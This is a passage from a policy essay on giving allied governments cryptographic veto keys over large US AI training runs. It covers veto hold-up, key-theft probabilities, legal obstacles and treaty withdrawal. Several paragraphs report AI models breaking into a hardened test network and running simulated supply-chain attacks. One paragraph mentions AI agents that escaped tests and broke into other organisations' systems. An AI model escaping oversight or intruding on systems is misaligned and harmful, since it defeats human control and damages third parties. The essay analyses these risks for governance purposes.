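Péter Magyar, who succeeded Orbán after the April 2026 election, kept using the veto. Before taking office, he said Hungary would release the loan once the oil was flowing. In June his government let the first group of Ukraine's membership negotiations begin after Ukraine agreed to changes in the rights of its Hungarian minority (Jarábik (2026), in *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*). Hungary blocked progress again in September.

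After Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, Hungary allowed two more groups of EU membership talks to open in October but refused to open the last two (Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*). On 20 November diplomats expected Hungary to give way on those too, according to Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026). KP.UA's *Угорщина розблокувала два останні переговорні кластери для вступу України до ЄС* reports that the EU then approved opening them.

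Magyar's vetoes have been shorter than Orbán's, and his main demand, minority rights, is relevant to EU membership. But his government, though friendlier, still found the veto too useful to give up. Choosing trustworthy key holders would therefore reduce the use of vetoes to extract concessions, but wouldn't end it.

### Rules against obstruction

Requiring fewer signatures is the most direct remedy, but it has a drawback. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of eight allies, deciding independently, has a 60% chance of refusing during a real power grab and a 5% chance of holding up an ordinary job.

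| Allied signatures needed | Chance of blocking a power grab | Chance of holding up an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 6 of 8 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 8 (MacAskill's rule) | 83% | 0.04% |
| 4 of 8 | 59% | Under 0.01% |

On these numbers, requiring six signatures instead of eight nearly eliminates hold-up and reduces protection only slightly. The numbers assume that allies decide independently, but American pressure on one would frighten the others, and several could agree to hold out together. Both columns are therefore too optimistic for the middle rows. Even so, the added protection from requiring all eight signatures doesn't seem to justify the greater risk of hold-up.

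A treaty could also limit the grounds for refusal, for example to evidence that a job would help someone seize power. An ally could not then refuse a job to get fighter jets. But a chip can only count signatures, so people would have to decide whether an ally's reason was valid. If American officials could overrule a refusal, the president would control the veto. It would be safer to let every refusal stand and have an independent panel judge it afterwards, with a penalty for invalid refusals, such as losing early access to new models. The penalty would have to be mild enough not to deter an honest ally.

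Having to give written reasons would embarrass a government that was using its veto to bargain for something unrelated, but embarrassment doesn't always deter governments. Hungary openly said it was blocking the loan over oil. On the night of a coup, a minister may want to refuse by staying silent, so the treaty should allow a few weeks to supply the reasons.

If an objection expired automatically, an ally could demand less. In the earlier example, a four-week limit would cut the most Canada could ask for from $10 billion to $4 billion. Four weeks might be long enough to stop an open coup, but a president who was gathering power gradually could wait for the objection to expire. The treaty could instead let one ally block a job for a week, and require four allies to keep it blocked. It would have to limit how often each ally could block a job alone, or one government could block the same job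 every week.

Some Europeans want to suspend the voting rights of a member that abuses its vote. *Suspend Hungary's Voting Rights to Save the EU's Credibility* (Landsbergis, 2025) argued that failing to penalize Hungary would invite more disruption. The EU never managed to suspend a member's vote under Article 7. For compute, suspension is the most dangerous remedy, because a usurper could use it to remove critics. If MacAskill's nine founders suspended three allies and kept the two-thirds rule, the president would need only three allied signatures instead of five. If the number of signatures stayed the same, the president would need all five remaining allies, and any one of them could block the job. A delay of several months before any suspension took effect would at least stop a president from using it during a coup.

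Allies could compromise by setting a high threshold for deciding which kinds of work are allowed and a lower one for approving each job. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) points out that the EU's treaties require unanimity for the basic decision to impose sanctions but only a qualified majority for the measures that carry it out. In practice, EU governments combine the two steps, which gives a single veto more power.

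### If China gains while the allies bargain

Long disputes could help a rival catch up. If the United States were six months ahead of China, a ten-week dispute over a major training run could use up more than a third of that lead. China could encourage such a delay by offering one key holder a trade deal. Ovádek says the EU's concessions to Hungary have often served Russian or Chinese interests too. China would need to win over only one ally under a unanimity rule, but four under MacAskill's rule.

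Allies could reduce this danger by consenting in advance to routine work, such as ordinary commercial services and small experiments, and signing off separately only on the largest training runs and on military or police work. An ally would then have few chances to block daily business to extract concessions.

But the largest training runs and military jobs are also the ones the United States would most want to speed up in a race with China, so an ally would still have its best opportunities to extract concessions. A president planning a power grab could also point to China as a reason to skip the allies' review.

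## Do more key holders make the system less secure?

Adding key holders makes some attacks harder and others easier. Under a threshold rule, an attacker who wants to forge the allies' consent has to steal several keys, so extra holders help. But if each holder can halt the clusters alone, or sees the secret details of every request, each extra holder gives attackers one more government to break into.

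### Forged consent, blocked work and leaked secrets

A president planning a power grab would want to steal enough keys to authorise a job the allies had refused. A foreign rival or a blackmailer might prefer to disable enough keys to stop lawful work. A spy might ignore the keys and copy the commercial or military information that key holders receive to judge requests.

Suppose any k of n holders can authorise a job. Forging consent takes k stolen keys. Blocking a job takes n − k + 1 disabled keys, because that leaves only k − 1 holders who can still sign. If each holder has the same probability p of losing control of its key, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least m holders lose control is

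P(m) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = m, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n. Setting m to k gives the chance of forged consent, and setting it to n − k + 1 gives the chance of blocked work. If a single loss is enough to do the damage, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an illustrative 10% chance that each holder loses control of its key in a given year. The last row shows MacAskill's group of nine, and the other rows apply the same two-thirds rule to smaller groups.

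| Rule | Forged consent | Lawful work blocked | At least one holder loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 47% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 61% |

The right-hand column is the chance that an attacker gains the power to halt the clusters if each member has its own stop key. It is also the chance of a leak if every member receives the same secrets and each has a 10% chance of losing them.

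Separate stop keys and shared secrets are only as secure as the most careless member, because an attacker needs to compromise only one. Forging consent requires compromising more members. An attacker with the keys of the five most careless of nine members still could not authorise anything, although disabling four would be enough to block a job.

The figure for forged consent understates the risk in a power grab, because the president would already have the American key and would need only five of the eight allied ones. The chance of getting those five is 0.04%, which is about seven times the forged-consent figure but still small.

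### Spies at Los Alamos and breaches in 2026

Governments that share secrets depend on one another's vetting. Britain cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had fled Nazi Germany in 1933, to work on its atomic project from 1941. He moved to the United States in 1943 and later joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The Americans accepted him because the British had assured General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, that their security service had cleared everyone they sent. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. American codebreakers exposed him, and in 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. His arrest interrupted atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada, according to the British government history *What's the Context?* (2020).

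Excluding the British would not have kept Los Alamos secure. In *The fourth atomic spy*, Carr and McGehee (2021) name three wartime spies there besides Fuchs, all of them Americans. They judge that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful, because he had played a major part in developing the implosion bomb. Oscar Seborer, one of the three Americans, was an army technician who saw much less of the project. His spying became public only in 2019 (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*), so there may have been others who are still unknown.

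Two of the allies in MacAskill's plan disclosed breaches in the second half of 2026. Canada confirmed that attackers had stolen data from government networks in an incident affecting about 125,000 documents (SecurityWeek, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*, 2026). In South Korea, intruders had access to a foreign ministry training system for nearly ten months. The ministry told the public five months after detecting the breach (Park, *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack*, 2026). Its regular security checks did not cover the server, according to SC Media's *South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs data breach impacts thousands* (2026), which puts the number of people affected at about 6,000.

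An online course for diplomats has far weaker protection than a key vault should have, so these cases are weak evidence for the right value of p. The delay is more worrying, because if South Korea kept quiet for five months about a stolen key, the other holders would not know that an attacker needed one fewer key.

### What attackers can now do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be hard to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models had no human help and that the testers had not planted a way in. In April, the best model in AISI's tests finished an easier, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

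Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking nine networks like the one in the test would cost about $1,500, so an attacker has little reason to target only one ally and could try all of them at once.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. The network was also small and unlike most real ones. An offline vault with guards would be a harder target. But a president who controlled the leading AI companies could use stronger, unreleased models, also without safeguards.

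A threshold rule works best when each holder is already fairly secure. If better attacks doubled p from 10% to 20%, the chance of blocked work would rise from 0.8% to 8.6%. The chance of forged consent would rise almost fiftyfold, to 0.3%.

### Nine locks from the same factory

These figures all depend on one ally's loss of a key not making another ally more likely to lose its own. That condition fails when allies use the same equipment. If all nine governments stored their keys in the same model of device, and there were a 1% chance that an attacker found a flaw that opened every one, the chance of forged consent would be at least 1%, more than 150 times the figure in the table.

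The supplier may also be working for the attacker. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages of customers, who included NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. An AI model might be able to attack a supplier without owning it. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the model attacked simulated software projects, without touching any real systems.

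No supplier should equip more than n − k holders. If six of nine holders must approve a job, that means at most three. A flaw in one supplier's devices would then not be enough to forge consent or block a job. The allies should also avoid American suppliers where they can, since a president might order an American company to weaken its product.

Different equipment helps less if the same attacker targets every ally with the same tools. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with AI hacking software. The attackers mainly used one package, which had reportedly also been used against the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, which an ally can fix.

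The US government would be the most dangerous common attacker. Its agencies might more easily infiltrate the four allies in MacAskill's plan that already share intelligence with the US, and a president who obtained their four keys would need only one more.

### Keeping keys and replacing them

A government can keep its key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs messages without revealing the key and erases it if someone opens the case. The United States and Canada jointly certify such devices at four levels of protection. Allies worried about an American president would also want to run their own tests.

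Keys are easier to protect than AI models. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on securing model weights, says cryptographers know from decades of trial and error that a key can sign 100 million times without being exposed. Nevo knows of no equally reliable way to protect the weights of a model connected to the internet. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that the highest of RAND's five security levels is meant to withstand organisations with more than 1,000 spies, hackers and other specialists. A consent key would need that level, because its likely attackers include the American intelligence agencies.

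People remain a weakness at any level. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked secrets from America's National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. Each key holder could likewise require two people to approve its signature, so that bribing one official would not be enough to obtain it.

Requiring several officials to approve a job doesn't help if they all see a false description of it. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers had tampered with an outside company's software that displayed the transfers, so the signers unknowingly approved the theft with their genuine keys. Key holders would need to check each request on separate equipment, ideally from different suppliers, before signing it.

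Old keys are also a danger because a thief can collect them over time. If each holder had a 10% chance each year of having its key stolen and nobody replaced any keys, a thief who kept every stolen key would have a 61% chance of holding at least six after ten years. Replacing all the keys once a year would keep the chance of forged consent below 0.1% over the decade.

Replacing keys is awkward in Petrie's design because the public keys are built permanently into the chips. Cryptographers worked out a possible remedy in the 1990s. The chips would recognise a single public key, and the governments would split the matching private key between them, as in Shamir's scheme. At regular intervals, they would jointly add a new random polynomial, whose value at zero is zero, to the one that defines their shares. This changes every share but not the private key, so the chips need no alteration. A share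 stolen before the change can't be combined with one stolen after it. The method depends on every government erasing its old share, because six old shares would still work together.

The allies would have to practise replacing keys, because even experts find it hard. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, first changed the master key that secures that system in October 2018, after a year's delay because some network operators were not ready. In 2020 it postponed a ceremony for using the key because a safe would not open. A similar delay at four key holders would halt a cluster even without an attack.

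### What key holders must be told

Unlike a stolen key, which can be replaced, a leaked secret can't be taken back. The difference between Fuchs and Seborer suggests that the amount each person sees matters, as well as the number of people who see it. Key holders need to know a job's size and purpose, which model it uses, who ordered it and whose instructions the model will follow, but they don't need the weights, the training data or the company's code.

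| What the holder needs to know | How to check it with little disclosure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How large the job is | Signed receipts from the chips | Needs new hardware |
| Whether the approved model is the one running | Comparing the models' digital fingerprints in a sealed part of the processor | Today's chips may not withstand a state attacker |
| Whether a training run matches its description | Rerunning random samples of the work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
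| Whose instructions the model follows | Joint inspectors, or an AI system that both sides trust | May miss a hidden loyalty |
| What a military job is for | Allied officers on site | The officers learn the secret |

Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least, but proving an entire frontier training run would take far more computation than the run itself. Checking random samples would take much less. The company would record a fingerprint of the model at many points during training, and inspectors would later choose some stretches at random and repeat them. If the company had lied about a tenth of the stretches, checking 30 of them would have a 96% chance of exposing the lie. But inspectors could do this only after training had started, so it would help an ally decide whether to renew permission, not whether to grant it in the first place.

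The 2024 paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most such methods need years of research. But it estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG, the guarded chip enclosure, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such tools are ready, physical inspection can often serve the same purpose.

Inspectors could also reduce the number of people who see the secrets. The United States could show the details to one allied team inside the data centre instead of sending them to nine governments, and the team would tell the governments only whether the job met the agreed rules. If each government independently had a 10% chance of leaking, a single team with the same chance would cut the risk of a leak from 61% to 10%. However, all nine governments would then depend on the same few people, and a president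 who deceived or bribed the team could get genuine signatures from every ally. Two teams reporting separately would be harder to deceive or bribe, but would raise the chance of a leak to 19%.

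## Would US law and politics allow a foreign veto?

An allied veto would need a basis in American law, because American companies own most frontier compute and could otherwise refuse to install the locks that enforce it. Congress could probably require allied consent for large commercial computing jobs if it wrote the rules itself and left the allies little discretion, though no court has decided the question. A veto over the military's own computers would be much harder to defend. Politics is a bigger obstacle than law for now, since Washington has retaliated against allies for far milder claims over American technology companies.

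### Four legal forms

The veto could rest on a treaty, an act of Congress, an executive agreement or private contracts.

| Form | Who must agree | Would it bind American companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Only if the text clearly does so, or Congress also passes a law |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a presidential veto | Yes |
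| Executive agreement | The president alone | Not without authority from an existing law |
| Contract | The companies and their suppliers | Only those that sign |

Under *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty alone may not make a foreign veto enforceable in American courts. Texas police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling bound the United States internationally but that American courts did not have to enforce it, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court reasoned that neither the treaties nor Congress had clearly made such rulings domestic law, and that the president could not do so alone.

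If a treaty on AI compute had the same gap, a company that ignored a Canadian refusal would put the United States in breach of the treaty, but no American judge would have to stop the company. McGinnis (2009) argues in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* that the Court was right to want a clear statement, because Americans find it harder to monitor and correct foreign decision-makers than their own agencies.

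An executive agreement is the quickest form of agreement to make, but the weakest. Roosevelt's secret promise at Quebec was an executive agreement, and Congress later undermined it without knowing it existed. Hathaway (2009) argues that international agreements made by a president alone weaken democratic accountability, and that those with wider political support can work better.

### Can Congress give a decision to foreigners?

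The Constitution limits every form of international agreement. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England, and the government relied on an agreement with Britain to court-martial her. The Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try civilian family members for capital crimes in peacetime. Four justices added that no foreign agreement could give the government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

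One restraint is the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to make law. Congress may let an agency fill in the details if the law supplies a principle to guide it, and private bodies may help if the agency keeps the final say. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied these rules in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, used a private company's estimates to set the charges that pay for subsidised phone and internet service. The Court upheld this six to three because the company only advises the FCC, which "is in control" (quoted by SCOTUSblog).

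To meet that standard, an allied veto would have to become advisory. Allied officials could lawfully advise an American agency about a training run, but a president who controlled the agency could ignore them, which would defeat the purpose of the veto.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, came closer to the question of a foreign veto in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, member countries meet to decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide farmers may still use. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more than those decisions permitted. The court held that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce, and suggested that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions. The United States had agreed to those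 unanimous decisions, whereas an allied veto would have to work even when the American government opposed it.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* went. The Opinio Juris post "NRDC v. EPA" (2006) described very wide implications for international organisations. Judge Edwards, who concurred in the ruling, called the holding "precise and limited" because it concerned agreements the parties made after ratification.

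Under Edwards's reading, Congress could create the veto with a statute that forbids any training run above a stated size unless five of eight named governments have approved it. The allies would then decide whether a run met a condition Congress had set, without making new law.

Congress has made other rules depend on outsiders' consent. A 1935 law let the government require inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1939. American drug law goes further. The attorney general must control a drug when a treaty requires it, and a United Nations commission can add drugs to the treaty's lists. But *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), a law review article, argues that this delegation goes too far and that the limits on such delegations remain unclear.

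Two zoning cases suggest how Congress should word the rule. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ban on billboards in residential streets that neighbours could lift by consenting. In 1928 it struck down a Seattle rule that required neighbours' consent for a home for the elderly poor, because the neighbours could refuse out of selfishness or whim. Chicago could have banned billboards outright, whereas the Seattle home was harmless. Congress would therefore do better to ban very large unlocked jobs as dangerous and let allies lift the ban than to declare the jobs lawful and let allies object. Nobody knows whether judges would extend this reasoning from neighbours to foreign governments.

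### Scholars on delegation abroad

Julian Ku, a critic of international delegation, says international organisations are "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control". Zaring quotes him in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* and reports that Curtis Bradley, another prominent scholar of foreign relations law, agrees. Congress can cut an American agency's budget or question its director, but it has little control over an international organisation.

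Edward Swaine draws the opposite lesson from the Constitution, which divides power between the states and the federal government partly to prevent tyranny. He argues that sharing power with institutions abroad can serve many of the same purposes. The main benefit of an allied key is the same independence that worries Ku.

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) treats grants of power to international bodies as less exceptional than critics do. Most of this debate concerns organisations in which the United States has a seat or a vote. Bradley and Kelley (2008) define international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body. Eight governments each holding a separate key don't quite fit that definition, and the arrangement would be harder to defend because the United States would have no say within any of those governments. A joint board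 with an American member would look more like existing practice, but it would need a rule to stop that member from overruling the rest.

### Inspectors who can look but not stop anything

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must normally be a federal officer appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. A Canadian official holding a veto over American compute would not be one. Some scholars raised the same objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into American chemical plants. The Justice Department argued in 1996 that the clause does not apply when authority goes to people outside the federal government, but later administrations have read the clause more strictly.

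The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed a law the next year to carry it out. If a company refuses entry to the convention's international inspectors, the government must obtain a warrant before they can go in. The inspectors observe and report but cannot close a plant, and the president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. These inspections are a good model for allied visits to data centres, but copying the president's power of refusal would let a usurper keep inspectors out when they were needed.

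Trade panels are a better precedent for binding decisions. Since 1989, panels of five Americans and Canadians have been able to review import duties on Canadian goods in place of American courts, and a panel with a Canadian majority can overrule an American agency. Critics say this violates the Appointments Clause and takes work that belongs to federal judges. Appeals courts dismissed challenges in 1997 and 2006 without deciding whether the panels were constitutional. The panels only check whether the agency applied American law correctly, so a veto by allied key holders would be easier to defend legally if they too applied a written American standard.

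### The commander in chief's computers

Military compute raises a separate problem because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Presidents have let foreign officers direct American troops, as in 1918, when American divisions fought under the overall direction of the French marshal Ferdinand Foch. President Clinton's 1994 directive on peacekeeping limited the practice. A foreign commander could have "operational control" for a particular mission but could not change the mission or discipline American soldiers, and the president could take the troops back at any time.

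Michael New, an American soldier, tested this arrangement in 1995 by refusing to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. A court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and military appeals courts upheld it. In 1996, some members of Congress tried to restrict foreign control of American troops. The Justice Department answered that Congress could not take the choice of commander away from the president.

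A president could use the same argument against a law that put allied locks on the Pentagon's computers. Supporters could reply that Congress funds the armed forces and makes rules for them, and that deciding which machines they may use differs from directing a battle. They could also cite Eisenhower, who accepted a British veto over the Thor missiles, although Britain owned those missiles and they stood on British soil.

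Congress could avoid much of this dispute by requiring the locks only on commercial clusters, whoever the customer is. The military would then need allied consent to run a large job on a rented Microsoft cluster but not on its own machines. This law would be easier to defend, but a president who wanted to escape it would have a reason to build more government clusters.

### What the companies could claim

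Companies could argue that forcing a cluster to sit idle is a taking of their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment. A $10 billion cluster with a useful life of four years would lose about $190 million of its value during a four-week refusal. Courts have been reluctant to treat temporary limits as takings, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building ban near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Stationing allied officers in a data centre might be more open to challenge. In 2021 the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, although it made an exception for reasonable inspections required for a licence. Congress could reduce both risks by licensing large clusters and paying for long delays.

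A foreign veto could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of due process, because courts distrust laws that let one competitor regulate another. Several governments likely to hold keys want to build up their own AI companies, so an American company could reasonably suspect a ministry of delaying its model to help a local rival. Foreign governments usually have immunity in American courts for official decisions, so the company would probably have to sue the American agency that enforced the locks.

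A free-speech claim is harder to predict. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that computer code can be protected speech, and companies could argue that requiring approval for a training run is censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a censor to approve a film promptly or go to court to stop it. If that rule applied, an ally could not block a job just by staying silent, and the power to do so is one of the main attractions of a consent key. The Court has been more lenient towards permits that have nothing to do with content, such as permits for large gatherings in a park. A rule based on a job's size would have a good chance of qualifying for that leniency, unlike a refusal based on what a model might output.

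### The safest form

A treaty combined with an act of Congress looks safest for commercial clusters. The treaty would bind the United States to the other countries, and the statute would bind the companies. The statute should name the key holders, state which jobs need consent and on what grounds allies may refuse, and provide compensation for long delays. If the treaty could not get the 67 Senate votes it needs, Congress could approve the same agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, although a bill on this scale usually needs 60 Senate votes if opponents filibuster.

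Contracts avoid most of the constitutional problems because the Constitution mainly restrains governments. If a Taiwanese factory sold only chips with allied keys inside, an American company could accept those terms, and the allies would not be exercising federal power. But the president could easily interfere. The key holders would need details of each job, and the Commerce Department could require an export licence to share technical details with them. After the department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, companies would have to take that possibility seriously.

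The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can give foreign governments a binding veto over private activity inside the United States, so the veto's constitutionality would be uncertain even with both the treaty and the statute. Some justices who want stricter limits on Congress delegating its power have accepted looser limits in foreign affairs, where the president has independent constitutional powers. That reasoning would give little support to an allied veto, because the veto would limit the president's power.

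### Officials whom Americans cannot remove

Suppose a Texan company wants to train a model in Texas for American customers, and a minister in Tokyo blocks it. Americans can vote out a president or elect a Congress to repeal a bad law, but they can't vote out the minister, whose job is to serve the people of Japan and who may help them by slowing an American competitor. A veto would also be more intrusive than an ordinary treaty obligation, because foreign officials would keep making new decisions for as long as it lasted. Voters can usually judge a treaty in advance because it states what their country has promised. If the chips enforced the foreign officials' decisions, Congress could not undo them by repealing the statute. Law & Liberty, an American website on law and politics, objects on similar grounds to global institutions that answer to no nation.

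Hathaway (2008) answers these critics, whom scholars sometimes call the New Sovereigntists, partly by arguing that a state uses its sovereignty when it agrees to limit itself. The United States did so when it let inspectors into its chemical plants in return for the right to have other countries' plants inspected. This argument is more convincing for the voters who approve the bargain than for their children. A treaty that expired after ten or fifteen years would let later voters reconsider, although a president could also use the renewal to end the veto.

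The allies' power could also be limited to blocking certain very large computing jobs. They would not be able to spend American money, change American law or order anyone to run a job. Guzman and Landsidle's *The Myth of International Delegation* argues that states have given international bodies much less real power than critics fear. That is reassuring about existing institutions, but it also means that an allied veto would give away more power than nearly all of them have received.

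If the United States also held keys to allied clusters, the arrangement would be equal on paper, but Americans would still give up far more than they received because so little compute is outside the United States. The case for reciprocity is stronger when it includes powers that Washington already uses. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that would require American licences for advanced chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Voters in those countries cannot remove the American officials who decide on the licences.

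The sovereignty objection is persuasive against a broad veto over ordinary business, because American elections and courts can already correct most bad decisions. It has less force against a veto meant to stop a power grab, since Americans could not remove a successful usurper any more than they could remove a foreign official. If the power grab were gradual, though, allies would have to use the veto while many Americans still found the objection reasonable.

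### Washington's reaction to European rules

Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That June, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

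The dispute grew in July 2026, when a group of 25 American lawmakers urged Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later, the EU fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Trump announced an investigation the next day, threatened a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

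The AI Act could cause the next confrontation. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. An allied veto would reach much further into American research than the act does, because an ally with a consent key could prevent a training run in Texas from starting, whereas the Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine.

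On 19 November 2026, Trump addressed Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" of AI, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gave the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". Either wording would rule out an allied veto, but only the first would also rule out strong domestic rules. Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, which left some room for American safeguards.

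A new president might be friendlier to the idea, but the veto would still be hard to establish because it is meant to restrain the president, whose help is usually needed to create it. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and an act of Congress needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. A president close to leaving office might agree in order to restrain a successor, and a party that expected to lose the next election might vote for the law for the same reason.

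## Could the leading state withdraw or simply take the clusters?

A US president could leave a treaty on allied keys by giving notice, usually six months or a year ahead, and American courts have never stopped a president from leaving a treaty. A president who didn't want to wait could have troops occupy the clusters within hours. Either way, the allies' protection would depend on how long the chips stayed unusable without allied signatures.

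### Leaving with notice

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. The day after the treaty ended, Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that had not yet entered into force.

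The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020, and the exit took effect on 22 November, between Trump's election defeat and Joe Biden's inauguration. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, a guest post by the law professor David Koplow for Krepon (2020), describes a proposal by Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and diplomat. Jones suggested that the other 34 members ignore the withdrawal, which had broken an American law, and pause treaty business until Biden could cancel the exit. The members did not try this. Biden decided against rejoining, and the US Air Force retired its two observation aircraft.

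Withdrawals have since become more frequent. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and both exits took effect a year later. In January 2026 he told agencies to withdraw the country from 66 more bodies "as soon as possible", according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law.

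### Who may order a withdrawal

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1798 Congress declared four treaties with France no longer binding, and for most of the nineteenth century it shared such decisions with the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) reports that presidents have mostly acted alone since then, even when a treaty had no withdrawal clause. Leaving that clause out of a treaty on AI compute would therefore not stop a president determined to withdraw.

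The Supreme Court has considered the question only once, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it was a political dispute that courts should avoid. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a ruling because Congress had not formally opposed the withdrawal, but said the Court would have to rule if Congress did.

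Congress came closer to opposing a withdrawal in 2019, when it required 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The administration ignored the requirement, and in 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress has no power to restrict treaty withdrawals. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, was one of the law's advocates, according to *Congress approves bill barring presidents from unilaterally exiting NATO*, from Senator Tim Kaine's office.

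Nobody has tested that law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) reports that Trump said in April 2026 he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, but he has not ordered a withdrawal. Lawfare explains that the law's drafters wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. Congress would have a better case than Goldwater did because the president would be breaking a statute. In 2012 the Supreme Court agreed to decide a similar conflict, over how passports describe Jerusalem, but the president won when the case returned three years later.

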